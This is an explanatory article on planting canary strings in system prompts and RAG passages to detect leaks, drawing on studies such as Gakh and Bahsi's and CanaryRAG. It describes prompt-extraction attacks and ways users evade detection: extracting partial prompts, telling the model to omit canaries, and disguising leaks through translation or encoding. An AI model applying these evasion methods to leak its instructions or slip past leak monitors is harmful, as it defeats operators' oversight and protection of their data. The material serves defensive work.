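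The line also marks the canary as a secret, so a user who asks the model whether it has any secrets may get the canary in reply and set off an alarm, although no instructions have leaked. This is plausible because most of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested revealed a code they were instructed to protect. Once the user has the string, they can tell the model in the next message to leave it out. Gakh pointed this out in his thesis before the 2025 experiment tried it.

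False alarms are a more immediate problem. Gakh and Bahsi don't give a separate false alarm rate for the canary check, but their other results show that, with the explanatory line, it flagged between 6 and 16 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Rebuff raises an alarm if any of its four checks does, and it flagged 34 of these prompts. The other three checks flagged 21, 7 and 0, which is at most 28 different prompts, so the canary check must have flagged at least 6. The researchers also tested their own combination of checks, which raises an alarm whenever the canary check does. It flagged 16 harmless prompts, so the canary check can't have flagged more than that.

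The false alarm rate was therefore between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. If the bank's assistant behaved the same way, a million harmless replies would produce 6,000 to 16,000 false alarms. Coincidence can't explain a rate this high, even with eight-character canaries, so the model must have been including the canary in its replies to harmless prompts.

A canary without the explanatory line may avoid this problem, but the evidence is weak. Gakh found no false alarms in 2024 after moving the canary, though he tested only 50 harmless prompts. A check with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce no false alarms on 50 prompts about 60 per cent of the time.

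An operator can test for such false alarms by adapting a method from *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). The paper put a PIN in a user's memory file, ordered the model never to disclose, hint at or encode anything in the file, and then gave the model harmless tasks such as generating 20 random numbers. To test a canary, the operator would ask for random hexadecimal strings, passwords or reference codes and count how often the canary appears. A model that has just read about a secret string might well use it when a customer asks for something random.

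### Why did the model leave the canary out?

Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model doesn't treat the canary as part of its "system instructions", "first commands" or whatever else the user asks for. After trying some prompts by hand, they concluded that the model treats Vigil's marks as comment delimiters and therefore skips the string between them. This is a conjecture, because they report no measurements in which only the marks changed.

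Some evidence counts against this explanation. Gakh mentions in his thesis that he also ran tests without the marks and saw no improvement, though he gives no figures. Rebuff, unlike Vigil, uses real HTML comment marks, yet its canary appeared far more often than Vigil's once Gakh had moved Rebuff's canary inside the prompt. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model does not treat Rebuff's marks as comment signs. The marks would then explain only Vigil's result, and the two tools' canaries also differ in length.

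A software fault could also produce a rate of zero. But in the 2024 experiment, the checker found Vigil's canary in a few replies after Gakh moved it, at a rate of up to 0.0023 per class. So at least in that experiment, the canary reached the model and the checker could recognise it.

Another possible explanation is the canary's position. A model copies a text from front to back, so it leaves out anything before the point where it starts. Gakh and Bahsi's system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant", a very common opening. If the model started copying at those words, it would reproduce the rest of the prompt but not the canary on the line above. This would explain why both tools failed with their default settings and why moving Rebuff's canary helped, but not why Vigil's canary was still missing after the move. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

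### Can a model copy a random string correctly?

GPT-3.5-turbo could copy a canary. Once told to, it wrote out all eight characters in up to 94 per cent of attempts. A long random string is still harder to write than an ordinary word because of how models split text into tokens.

A program called a tokenizer divides the text into model tokens, and a common word often gets one of its own. A random string has none, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from fragments, mostly of one to three characters. Vigil's sample canary, 1cbbe75d8cf4a0ce, might become

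1c · bbe · 75 · d · 8 · cf · 4 · a · 0 · ce

The exact division varies from model to model. In this case the model has to get ten model tokens right.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how models often copy text. The model finds where the sequence it has just written occurs in the text it has read, then writes whatever came next there. Researchers call the parts of the network that do this "induction heads". For example, after writing "1cbbe", the model finds "1cbbe" in the prompt and continues with "75".

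This works well for random strings because short sequences rarely repeat within them. Only about one in 840 random 16-character hexadecimal canaries contains the same four-character sequence more than once. A canary that used only two symbols, such as 0 and 1, would need 64 characters to reach 64 bits, and it would have to repeat some four-character sequences because only sixteen are possible.

Recent measurements support this account. Guo and colleagues asked leading models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 attempts for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly. A model that got one character in a thousand wrong would copy a 3,000-character string correctly only about 5 per cent of the time, so the real error rate must be much lower. A current model should therefore nearly always copy a 16-character canary correctly.

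Models copy repetitive text less reliably. Guo and colleagues found that models often wrote too many or too few characters when a string contained long runs of the same letter. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on long strings of two symbols and on lists of measurements, deliberately made repetitive. All three models failed on a substantial share of them. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the string less accurately when more of the blocks were left intact.

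The likely cause is that a repeated sequence matches several places in the text, and the model can't distinguish between them. This could affect even a random canary if the text around it is repetitive. Suppose the bank's prompt has twenty nearly identical paragraphs about transfer limits, with the canary between two of them. While copying one paragraph, the model might jump to the matching place in another and skip the canary.

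A similar mix-up could occur in a RAG system that puts the same label, such as "Document ID:", before each document's canary. Because the label doesn't distinguish between documents, the model might write the wrong document's canary. A checker that searched for all the canaries in the context would still raise an alarm, but the operator would think a different document had leaked. Both problems are predictions based on how models copy text, and no published test of canaries seems to have looked for either.

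### Would current models behave differently?

In the copying tests, the researchers asked for an exact copy of a given string, so the results don't establish how often a current model includes a canary in a leak. When someone asks for "your instructions", the model has to decide what counts as part of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo apparently left the canary out at that step.

Gakh and Bahsi also sent their 11,000 leak requests to two newer models. About 2 per cent succeeded against GPT-4o and 19 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but here they measured only whether the prompt leaked, not whether a canary leaked with it. Both models are now well out of date, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the canary experiment on a current model.

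It's hard to predict whether a current model would repeat the canary. It copies random strings reliably, which should make repetition more likely. But it may also be better at telling an operator's rules from a technical label, and so more inclined to leave the canary out when a user asks for the rules.

### Wrapping, placing and wording the canary

The safest choice for now is to leave out the comment-like marks. The evidence that they make the model skip the canary is weak, but they have no benefit over a plain label. HTML comments may also hide the canary from the user, because many chat pages convert a reply to HTML before displaying it. A user who then copies the visible text and posts it online will leak the prompt without the canary. The operator's checker would still find the canary in the original reply, but a later web search would not.

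The evidence on placement is somewhat stronger. A canary in front of the system prompt did worst in both experiments, so the operator should put it among the instructions, after the first sentence or two. In a longer prompt, one copy may not be enough. Gakh and Bahsi's prompt had only a few lines, so a canary inside it was close to every part of the text. The bank's prompt has 3,000 characters, and if a customer extracts only the last third, the leaked text won't contain a canary placed near the beginning. The bank could repeat the same string every thousand characters or so. The checker needs to find only one copy, and the early copy lets it stop a word-for-word leak before most of the rules are sent.

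The wording should present the canary as part of the instructions without calling it a secret. A separate line such as "Prompt ID: K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN" is simple, but the model may leave it out as a technical detail. The bank could instead write the string into a rule, such as "Rule set K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN applies to all transfers." A model that copies the rule word for word will also copy the canary. But the model might quote the rule set to a customer who asks about an ordinary transfer, which would set off a false alarm. There are no published test results for either wording.

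The operator therefore has to test the canary on the model it actually uses. The bank could send a range of leak requests, including plain ones, and compare each reply with the prompt to see whether the prompt leaked. It should not use the canary to identify leaks, because leaks without the canary would then not be counted. If 180 of 200 leaks contain the canary, the emission rate is about 90 per cent, give or take four percentage points. The bank can run the same requests with the canary in another position or with different wording to see which version the model repeats more often.

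Harmless prompts require a much larger test. If the bank tries 1,000 and gets no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million replies. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Past customer questions work well for this, provided the bank reruns them with the canary in place. It should repeat both tests whenever it changes models, because a design that works on one model may fail on another.

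## Should a canary look random or like ordinary text?

A random code is easy for a checker to find, but a user or the model can notice it just as easily and leave it out. A canary that reads like ordinary text is harder to notice, but the same words may turn up in a harmless reply, or the model may act on them.

A canary can be a fairly ordinary phrase, as long as the generator picks it at random from a very large number of possibilities. The checker has the exact string on record, so it can find four common words as reliably as sixteen random characters, whereas the user and the model can only recognize a canary by its appearance.

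### Seven forms and their weaknesses

The table gives a made-up example of each form and its entropy, assuming that a program picks every part at random.

| Form | Example | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN | 80 bits (16 characters from a set of 32) |
| Rare words | ullage quincunx brabble sestet | 40 bits (four words from a list of 1,000) |
| Unrelated common words | velvet tractor almond harbour | 52 bits (four words from a list of 7,776) |
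| Invented name in a rule | "Refer complaints about frozen accounts to Delmora Vintasek." | 40 bits (six syllables with 100 options each) |
| False fact | "Water boils at 12 degrees Celsius." | under 7 bits (one fact from a list of 100) |
| Fake credential | user svc-ledger, password q8VnT3xLw0ZbRk5H | 95 bits (16 letters and digits) |
| Invisible characters | "transfer limit" with 25 invisible characters in the gap | 65 bits (six kinds of character) |

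A canary made of random characters can stand out from the text around it. Nothing else in a bank's prompt looks like K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN, so a user who has never seen the string can still ask the model to leave it out by describing it. The same string would attract less attention in a coding assistant's prompt, which may be full of hashes and file names, and a user who asked the model to omit all codes would also lose useful material.

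Rare words stand out almost as much as random strings but have less entropy. Rarity doesn't create entropy. If an operator puts "ullage" in every prompt, the canary is rare but has no entropy. A model that tidies up the text may also replace a rare word with a familiar one. The main advantage of rare words is that even a fragment of the canary suggests a leak, since a bank's assistant would rarely write "quincunx" otherwise.

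Unrelated common words are probably easier to copy, because many of them are single model tokens. Lists of 7,776 words are popular for passphrases because 7,776 is 6⁵, so five throws of a die pick one word. The entropy of four words is

4 × log₂ 7,776 ≈ 4 × 12.9 ≈ 52 bits

which means about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences. This is ample for the bank's 100,000 live sessions, where the expected number of equal pairs is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. In an archive of 365 million canaries it is about 18, and a fifth word brings it down to 0.002. If the checker accepts the words in any order, 24 sequences count as the same canary, which costs 4.6 bits.

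These figures hold only if the operator accepts whatever the generator produces. An operator who keeps drawing until the words sound natural, and accepts one sequence in a thousand, loses ten bits of entropy. But an unedited sequence such as "velvet tractor almond harbour" makes no sense in a bank's prompt, and a user can ask the model to drop any nonsense. A translation will also replace all four words.

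An invented name inside a rule looks like part of the text that a person copying the prompt would want. It may also survive a paraphrase, since translators usually leave personal names unchanged. If the customer who asked for a summary in French had received the rule about frozen accounts, the reply might well have contained "Delmora Vintasek", whereas a random code would have had no such chance. If the summary gives only the surname, though, the remaining 20 bits are enough to check one session for its own canary. Among 100,000 live sessions, about 5,000 pairs would share a surname, so the bank couldn't reliably trace the leak to one session.

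An invented rule is risky because the model may follow it. It would then tell a customer with a frozen account to contact a person who doesn't exist, and the reply would set off a false alarm. The bank can reduce this risk by writing a rule for a case that never arises, such as "Close tickets from Delmora Vintasek without a reply." Even then, the model might mention the name when a customer asks whom to contact.

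A false fact is distinctive because it contradicts what the model has learned, but the model may correct it for the same reason. If the model paraphrases the statement, a text search won't find it. False statements about the bank's own business could mislead customers. Well-known false statements appear in jokes, quizzes and training data, so the model might write them without any leak.

A fake credential can trigger one alarm when the checker finds it in a reply and another when somebody tries to log in with it. The login alarm works even if the user disguised the leaked text and the checker missed it. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues tested this kind of bait in 2009 (*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*) by putting files with names such as "stolen passwords" on computers and posting the access details in online forums. Twenty people logged in during the first week, and five of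 them set off an alarm, mostly by trying login details from the files. Some of the others may only have been curious.

Those visitors found a file that appeared to contain passwords, whereas someone who extracts a chatbot's prompt may only want the instructions. The model may also withhold a fake password while copying the rest of the prompt, or, if it can use tools, it may try to log in itself. People have recognised some fake credentials by their structure, so the bait has to follow the same format as real ones. The account must give access to nothing, because the operator is putting its password where users may find it.

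### Characters that nobody can see

Invisible marks seem to avoid the conflict, since a reader has nothing to notice. Software can insert zero-width characters, replace ordinary spaces with other kinds of space, or swap the Latin letter "a" for the identical-looking Cyrillic one. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) uses all three methods to mark an organisation's documents. If someone uploads a marked document to a participating AI service, a filter detects the mark and blocks the upload before it reaches the model.

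The filter recovered every mark after ordinary handling and after routine clean-up of the text. Under deliberate attempts to destroy the marks, those made only of special characters no longer gave full coverage, but recovery stayed at 97 per cent for decoy documents that also had a mark in their wording. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote these documents and encoded the identifier in its choice of words. Adding more layers of marking didn't always help, because a badly chosen combination reduced recovery from 97 per cent to zero.

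These rates apply to text given to a model as input, but a prompt canary also has to appear in the model's output. The model generates that output one model token at a time, and it may well write plain spaces and Latin letters where the prompt had substitutes. Look-alike letters may also affect how the model understands the prompt. Raz and colleagues cite earlier work in which such letters got text past spam filters and toxicity detectors, so software can misread a word that looks normal to a person.

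Invisible marks make more sense in the stored prompt template. If an employee or an intruder copies the file, the special characters go with it, and no model has to reproduce them. A retyped copy or a photograph of the screen still won't contain them.

An operator can also mark the wording without GPT-2. If twenty sentences of a prompt each have four interchangeable versions, and the software picks one at random for every session, the combination encodes 40 bits. A user can't remove this mark without rewriting the rules. But five leaked sentences contain only ten bits, which would match about 100 of the bank's 100,000 live sessions. The operator would also have to make sure the assistant behaves the same way with every version.

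### Which form does a model detect most reliably?

*ContextLeak* compared three of these forms: 64 random hexadecimal characters, a string of 16 rare model tokens, and false facts such as "The sun rises in the west." The researchers gave a model 20 private examples of a task. In each run, they tossed a coin to decide whether to replace one example with a canary. They then asked a question designed to expose the canary, and an auditing program guessed from the output whether the canary had been in the context. The score is the share of correct guesses, so 50 per cent means no detectable leak and 100 per cent means a complete one.

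The tests used two tasks, classifying sentences as subjective or objective and summarising dialogues. They covered Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, all released in 2024 or 2025. Canaries made of random characters gave the best results on both tasks. In the dialogue task, they worked most consistently when the question presented the canary as a new dialogue to summarise. In the classification task, presenting the canary as a new sentence to classify also worked well. Asking directly whether the string was in the context worked well for classification too, except with Llama.

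This result favours random strings, but the test measures recognition more than copying. Both successful questions contained the canary, so the model only had to look for a match. In the classification task it didn't have to write the string, because it answered with a label. A leak check depends on the model writing out the canary when the user has asked for something else. This difference may explain why the canary's position hardly mattered in *ContextLeak*, while Gakh and Bahsi's canaries did worst at the front of the prompt, since a model that has the string in the question can look for it anywhere.

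*ContextLeak* also tried questions that asked the model to find an "incongruous string" without including the canary itself. A user could similarly ask a model to leave out any incongruous string. The paper doesn't test this, but a model that is better at finding strange text may also be better at removing it.

Smaller models did badly even with the canary in the question. The privacy method being tested combines several answers and adds random noise. Even without the noise, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 50.2 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 61.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the low scores to weaker instruction-following. An operator using a small model therefore can't assume that random characters will also work best with it.

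### Do unusual strings leave more trace?

Researchers who study what models memorise have usually preferred strange canaries, because a model has to learn them individually instead of predicting them from general patterns. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz et al., 2025) found that the strangest canaries are easy to detect in the model but leave little trace in the text it writes. The experiments used canaries in training data, not in prompts.

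They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on film reviews or news articles that included canaries. The model then wrote new reviews or articles, and the researchers tried to work out which canaries had been in the training data. They did this once with access to the model's probabilities and once with only the new texts. Their score is the chance that a canary from the training data ranks above one that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

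With access to the model, the researchers identified unusual canaries in the film reviews almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. When they had only the new reviews, they scored 0.62 to 0.68 for unusual canaries and 0.74 for canaries from real reviews. The difference was smaller for news. As the canaries became more like random sequences of model tokens, the score from the new texts fell towards 0.5. A model may memorize a random string but is unlikely to include it in a film review.

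The researchers then gave canaries an ordinary opening and an unusual ending, while keeping them equally unpredictable overall. On film reviews, 50-word canaries scored 0.76 when the first 30 words came from a real review and 0.67 when none did. On news, they scored 0.69 with no ordinary words, 0.65 with ten, and 0.72, the best score, with 20. Meeus and colleagues suggest that a familiar opening gives the model a place to start writing, and that it may then continue into the rest of the canary.

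It helps a prompt canary if random strings leave little trace in ordinary text, because harmless replies shouldn't contain the canary. A leak also differs from the situation in *The Canary's Echo*, since the model copies text from its prompt and doesn't have to recall anything from training. The traces in that paper were mostly slight changes in which words followed each other. The new texts hardly ever contained even eight consecutive words of a canary, so a search for the exact string would have found almost nothing.

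An ordinary opening followed by an unusual ending is still worth trying in a prompt. The bank could put its canary at the end of a rule, as in "For transfers between a customer's own accounts, apply rule set K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN." A model that has started to copy the sentence may be more likely to finish it.

### What makes a decoy convincing?

Security researchers faced the same conflict long before anyone planted canaries in prompts. Bowen and colleagues designed decoy documents to catch employees or intruders who search a computer for valuable files. They say a good decoy should be believable, enticing, conspicuous, detectable, variable, non-interfering and differentiable.

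A decoy's believability can be measured by giving attackers the decoy and a genuine document and asking them to pick the genuine one. The decoy is perfectly believable if they are right only half the time. An operator can adapt this test by showing people a prompt with 20 rules, one of them invented, and asking which is fake. If they find it in about one in 20 attempts, the rule blends in. The operator should also give a language model this test, because users can ask a model to find the fake rule.

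Decoys should also be variable enough that someone who has seen many still can't recognise the next one. Bowen and colleagues warn that a sentence shared by 100 decoys becomes a signature. The bank's sixteen characters change with each session, but the label "Prompt ID:" doesn't, so a user who has seen one leaked prompt can ask the model to omit that line in the next. A fixed prefix such as "BANK-CANARY-" or a pair of comment-like marks creates the same weakness. The operator should vary the wording around the canary as well as the string.

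Detectability and non-interference carry over easily from decoy documents to prompt canaries. A canary must trigger an alarm when it leaks, as a decoy must when someone uses it. It also mustn't make the assistant's answers worse, just as decoys mustn't keep the owner from finding real files. Enticement matters mainly for fake credentials, because other canaries can leak with the surrounding text without anyone choosing them. A prompt canary doesn't have to be conspicuous either, since the model reads the whole prompt.

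Differentiability means that the owner of a decoy document should always recognise it as fake, while a thief should not. This is harder to achieve in a prompt because the operator and the thief use the same model. If the prompt explains that Delmora Vintasek doesn't exist, the model won't send customers to her, but a user can ask it to leave out everything fictitious when it repeats the prompt. It's safer to keep this information in the checker, where the model can't read it.

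*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) divides the information in a similar way. It suggests that a website store, say, 20 passwords for each user, including 19 fakes called honeywords. A separate, well-protected server knows which one is real. A thief who steals and cracks the password file still has to guess which password is real, and trying a honeyword sets off an alarm. A method of making honeywords is called ε-flat if no thief can pick the real password with probability above ε. For 20 passwords that look equally plausible, ε is 1/20, so a thief who tries one has a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.

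The following list fails this test:

57\*flavors, 57\*flavrbn, 57\*flavctz

If a user's password is stored among decoys with random endings, a thief can guess that the real one is the one that ends in a word. A random code used as a canary among a bank's rules has the opposite problem, because the fake item stands out from the real ones. Juels and Rivest suggest making real passwords partly random too, by giving each user three random digits to add at the end. The bank could likewise give every rule a random reference code so that the canary wouldn't stand out.

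This remedy works less well for prompts. A password thief has to find the one real password to log in, whereas a thief who wants the bank's rules can delete every code and still have all the rules. A canary should therefore look genuine and resemble something the thief wants to keep. If one of 20 rules is invented and the thief can't tell which, deleting one rule at random removes the canary only 5 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of removing it, the thief has to delete 10 of the 20.

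However, writing convincing fakes automatically is difficult. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) call it "a deep and sophisticated challenge" even for passwords. An invented bank rule has to fit the other rules, differ in every session and not affect customers.

Fakes must also differ enough from real values to prevent accidental alarms. Juels and Rivest propose that the numbers at the end of a user's real and fake passwords differ by multiples of 13, so that one mistyped digit can't turn the real password into a fake. An invented name in a prompt shouldn't resemble a real employee's or product's name, especially if the checker accepts misspellings.

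### Matching the form to the threat

A random string in an ordinary sentence is the best starting point for detecting leaks to users who ask for the whole prompt word for word. The model should have no reason to quote that sentence in a harmless reply.

If users are likely to ask the model to repeat its prompt without any codes, the bank needs a canary that looks like part of the rules. Common words can help if they fit the text, for example as names of internal procedures, but four unrelated words in a row still stand out. An invented name in a plausible rule is harder to leave out and has the best chance of appearing in a translation or summary. It also needs the most testing on harmless questions, because the model may mention the name or follow the rule when answering them.

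A fake credential is mainly useful against people looking for a way into the operator's systems, and only if the operator monitors the login. Invisible characters are better suited to stored templates. Rare words and false facts are poor choices for a prompt because other forms offer the same advantages with fewer problems.

Planting two kinds of canary makes sense if users have a strong reason to evade the check or if a paraphrase would do as much damage as an exact copy. The two should fail for different reasons. An instruction to omit anything strange would remove both a random string and a set of rare words, but it would probably leave an invented name in place. Suppose that the string appears in 80 per cent of leaks and the name in 60 per cent. If the two fail independently, at least one appears in 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92 per cent of leaks. If the name appears only in leaks that also contain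 the string, the total stays at 80 per cent.

The operator can test both canaries on the same leaks and count how often the name appears without the string. It should count false alarms separately, because the harm from customers seeing the name in harmless replies can outweigh the benefit of catching a few more leaks. An internal assistant whose users have little interest in its instructions probably doesn't need the name.

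## What happens when someone tries to leave the canary out?

A prompt can leak without setting off the canary alarm in three ways. In a partial leak, the user obtains a part of the prompt that contains no canary. In suppression, the user gets the model to copy the text around the canary but not the canary itself. In disguise, the model writes out the canary in a form that a plain text search misses. The bank's log records no alarm in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. Planting more canaries helps against partial leaks but does little against suppression and nothing against disguise.

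### Spacing canaries to catch partial leaks

Even a simple question can cause a partial leak. A customer who asks for the exact wording of the assistant's rule on frozen accounts may get only that rule. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), which covered 46 system prompts and seven model families, found that models often revealed only part of a prompt, such as its policies or its structure.

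An operator can limit how much text leaks unmarked by planting several canaries. Suppose that each canary has c characters and that g characters of ordinary text separate one from the next. The longest continuous excerpt without a complete canary starts at the second character of one canary and stops just before the last character of the next. It contains c − 1 characters of each canary and the whole gap between them:

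longest unmarked excerpt = g + 2(c − 1)

Five evenly spaced canaries divide the bank's 3,000 characters of rules into six stretches of 500. If each canary has 32 characters, an unmarked excerpt can have at most 500 + 2 × 31 = 562 characters. With 16-character canaries the limit is 530, so the number of canaries matters far more than their length. The table shows the limits for 32-character canaries:

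| Canaries | Gap | Longest unmarked excerpt | Characters added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,531 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,062 | 64 |
| 5 | 500 | 562 | 160 |
| 11 | 250 | 312 | 352 |
| 29 | 100 | 162 | 928 |

(With a single canary, an excerpt can overlap it at only one end, so the limit is g + c − 1.) The later rows add more canaries for smaller gains. Twenty-nine canaries would make up almost a quarter of the lengthened prompt, and each one is another string the model might mention in a harmless reply.

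Most excerpts shorter than the limit still have some chance of containing a canary. If an excerpt of x characters starts at a random point, away from the ends of the prompt, that chance is

(x − c + 1) ÷ (g + c)

for any x from c up to the limit. With five canaries, a 300-character excerpt has a chance of 269 ÷ 532, or about 51 per cent.

In practice, users ask for rules rather than random stretches of text. Suppose the bank's prompt has 20 rules, five of which contain a canary. A customer who extracts one rule has a 25 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, and one who extracts five different rules has a chance of about 81 per cent. This assumes that the model copies the canary along with the rule and that the customer doesn't know which rules are marked. To keep customers from learning this, the software should mark different rules in each session. The bank can mark more important rules,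 such as the transfer limits, every time and vary the rest.

The bank could plant the same string five times, which is simplest, or use five different strings. Different strings show which part of the prompt leaked. They may also prevent a copying error, because a model that has just written a string found in five places might continue from the wrong place and skip several rules.

### Suppression and disguise

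Spacing canaries out doesn't help much when a user tells the model to omit them, because one instruction can cover every canary in the prompt. But a missing canary doesn't prove that the user gave such an instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo left out Rebuff's and Vigil's canaries without anyone asking it to.

Suppression leaves the rules in plain words, so a program that compares the reply with the prompt can still recognise them. Gakh and Bahsi point out that this comparison works whether or not the model repeats the canary. Disguise can defeat both the canary and the comparison. *PSM* (2025), a paper on making prompts harder to extract, tested a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words of the system prompt. In one test, the filter reduced the rate of successful extraction from 59 to 3 per cent. When the attacks also used other languages, it reduced the rate only from 59 to 48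 per cent.

Some ways of disguising a leaked prompt are more likely to alter the canary than others. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, requests to rewrite the prompt in a structured file format worked best, often succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time. Requests to encode it in other symbols worked less well. This is fairly good news for canary detection, because changing the format rearranges the text around a string but needn't alter the string itself. If the model includes the canary, a plain search may still find it.

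Software can undo some disguises before it searches, but only those its developers have thought of. Gakh and Bahsi expect that a checker will struggle to counter every transformation a capable model can perform. CanaryRAG, the defence for RAG systems by Xie and colleagues, instead tests whether a request interferes with the copying of canaries, so it doesn't have to identify the disguise the user has chosen.

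### How CanaryRAG turns a missing canary into an alarm

CanaryRAG protects document stores, which may hold medical conversations, company emails or product documents. Attackers who target these stores are more persistent than those who target system prompts. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* that an attacker can send query after query and piece the store together from the answers. Most defences try to make this harder by rejecting suspicious requests, restricting which passages the system retrieves, or telling the model to summarise passages instead of repeating them. CanaryRAG tries to detect the attack instead.

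CanaryRAG inserts random strings into the retrieved passages before the model reads them, so the document store stays unchanged. The checker stops any reply from the main model that contains one of these strings.

At the same time, CanaryRAG sends the request to a small model in a second run, hidden from the user, with an instruction to reproduce the canaries. This run doesn't need all the retrieved passages, so CanaryRAG picks one at random. The alarm usually goes off only if more than one canary is missing, because models sometimes make copying mistakes.

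An instruction to leave out odd-looking codes may keep canaries out of the main reply, but it also affects the second run, where they should appear. If the user asks for the codes to be disguised instead, the second model alters the canaries, and the checker counts them as missing.

### What CanaryRAG achieved against ordinary extraction

Xie and colleagues built three question-answering systems, each with 500 passages. Small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. The researchers attacked each system with Pirates of the RAG and RAG-Thief, two published methods that use earlier replies to choose the next query. Each attack began with ten prompts on the topic of the passages and had up to 1,500 attempts. Without those ten prompts, the attacks recovered nothing from the systems that CanaryRAG protected.

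The table gives the percentage of passages recovered, counting a passage only if the reply closely resembled it in both wording and meaning. RAGFort is an earlier defence that reorganises the store's index and restricts what the model can write.

| System and attack | No defence | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (Llama-3.1-8B), Pirates | 97.4 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
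| Medical advice, RAG-Thief | 73.4 | 65.4 | 37.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia (Qwen3-8B), Pirates | 78.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 8.8 |
| Biomedicine (Llama-3.2-3B), Pirates | 71.0 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
| Biomedicine, RAG-Thief | 63.4 | 29.4 | 38.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Computation, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 4.80 | 3.25 | 1.90 |

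On average, CanaryRAG reduced the share of recovered passages from about 72 to 3 per cent. A fourth defence, which only filtered and reordered the retrieved passages, left it at 0.98 times the undefended level. CanaryRAG did much worse than its average against RAG-Thief on the Wikipedia system, where the attack still recovered 8.8 per cent, or about 44 of the 500 passages. With summaries, it recovered 10.4 per cent. Given the margins of error (3.6 and 3.0 points), the two defences may be equally good in that case.

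In another respect, the figures understate the protection, because the attackers could keep trying after every alarm, whereas a real operator could block a user who triggers several.

The second run accounts for most of the extra computation. It needed a lot in these tests because the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, was about as large as the models it guarded. With a much larger main model, the proportional increase would be smaller, since the second model can stay the same size. Answers took hardly any longer because the two runs take place at the same time, but part of the main reply may reach the user before the second run has finished. To be sure of stopping a leak that contains no canary, the operator has to hold the reply back until both results are in.

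The canaries made little difference to ordinary users. Xie and colleagues used BERTScore, a similarity measure, to compare the systems' answers with reference answers by human experts. The canaries lowered the score by no more than 0.003 on any system. The false alarm rate was 0.13 per cent for the medical questions, 0.08 per cent for Wikipedia and 0.15 per cent for biomedicine. At these rates, a million harmless questions would produce between 800 and 1,500 false alarms, each cutting off an answer the user should have received.

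The false alarm rate could well be higher at the bank. The test questions came from collections of factual questions, which seldom include instructions on how to write the answer. A bank customer might ask for a reply in French, or in one short sentence. That could stop the second model from reproducing the canaries exactly, and the checker would then flag an ordinary request as an attempt at evasion. The bank should include such requests when it measures false alarms.

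### Users who know about the canaries

The tests on evasion used only the medical system. The delay in these attacks was intended to let the second run finish its task undisturbed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that CanaryRAG detected:

| Attack | Without the second run | With the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Suppression with delay | 51.8 | 94.1 |
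| Disguise with delay | 23.4 | 95.6 |

The second run adds only one percentage point against ordinary extraction, so an operator who expects no evasion can save the cost.

Even without the second run, CanaryRAG caught about half of the suppression attempts, probably because Llama-3.1-8B often copied the canaries despite being told not to. A current model follows instructions more reliably, so it would probably leave them out more often, and the plain check might catch fewer than half.

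Stronger main models could also make the second run less reliable. In these tests, the two models had similar abilities, so an instruction that worked on one was likely to work on the other. If a large model answers the customers and a small one does the second run, a user might choose a disguise that only the large model can carry out. The small model might ignore the instruction and reproduce the canaries normally, and the checker would not flag anything. Using the large model for both runs would avoid this but would cost more. Xie and colleagues' results don't show how serious this problem is, because none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

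A miss also matters more for a system prompt than for a document store, because one reply is enough to leak the bank's whole prompt. CanaryRAG catches 94 per cent of attempts, and at that rate about one suppression attempt in 17 would succeed unnoticed. A thief copying a document store needs hundreds of replies and will find it hard to avoid detection in all of them.

An operator protecting a system prompt this way doesn't have to show the second model the real rules. The second run only tests whether a request interferes with copying, so any harmless text containing canaries might work, though nobody appears to have tested using it.

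### Where to put the canaries in a passage

Xie and colleagues also compared three positions on the medical system, again by the percentage of attacks detected:

| Position | Ordinary extraction | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Between passages | 97.4 | 88.4 |
| At the end of sentences | 98.1 | 93.0 |
| At the start of sentences | 98.2 | 94.1 |

The canary's position hardly matters if the attacker copies everything. When attackers tried to evade detection, canaries between passages missed 11.6 per cent of attacks, while canaries at the start of sentences missed 5.9 per cent. This fits the difference in spacing, since canaries between passages leave each whole passage unmarked, and an attacker can extract part of it without reaching a canary.

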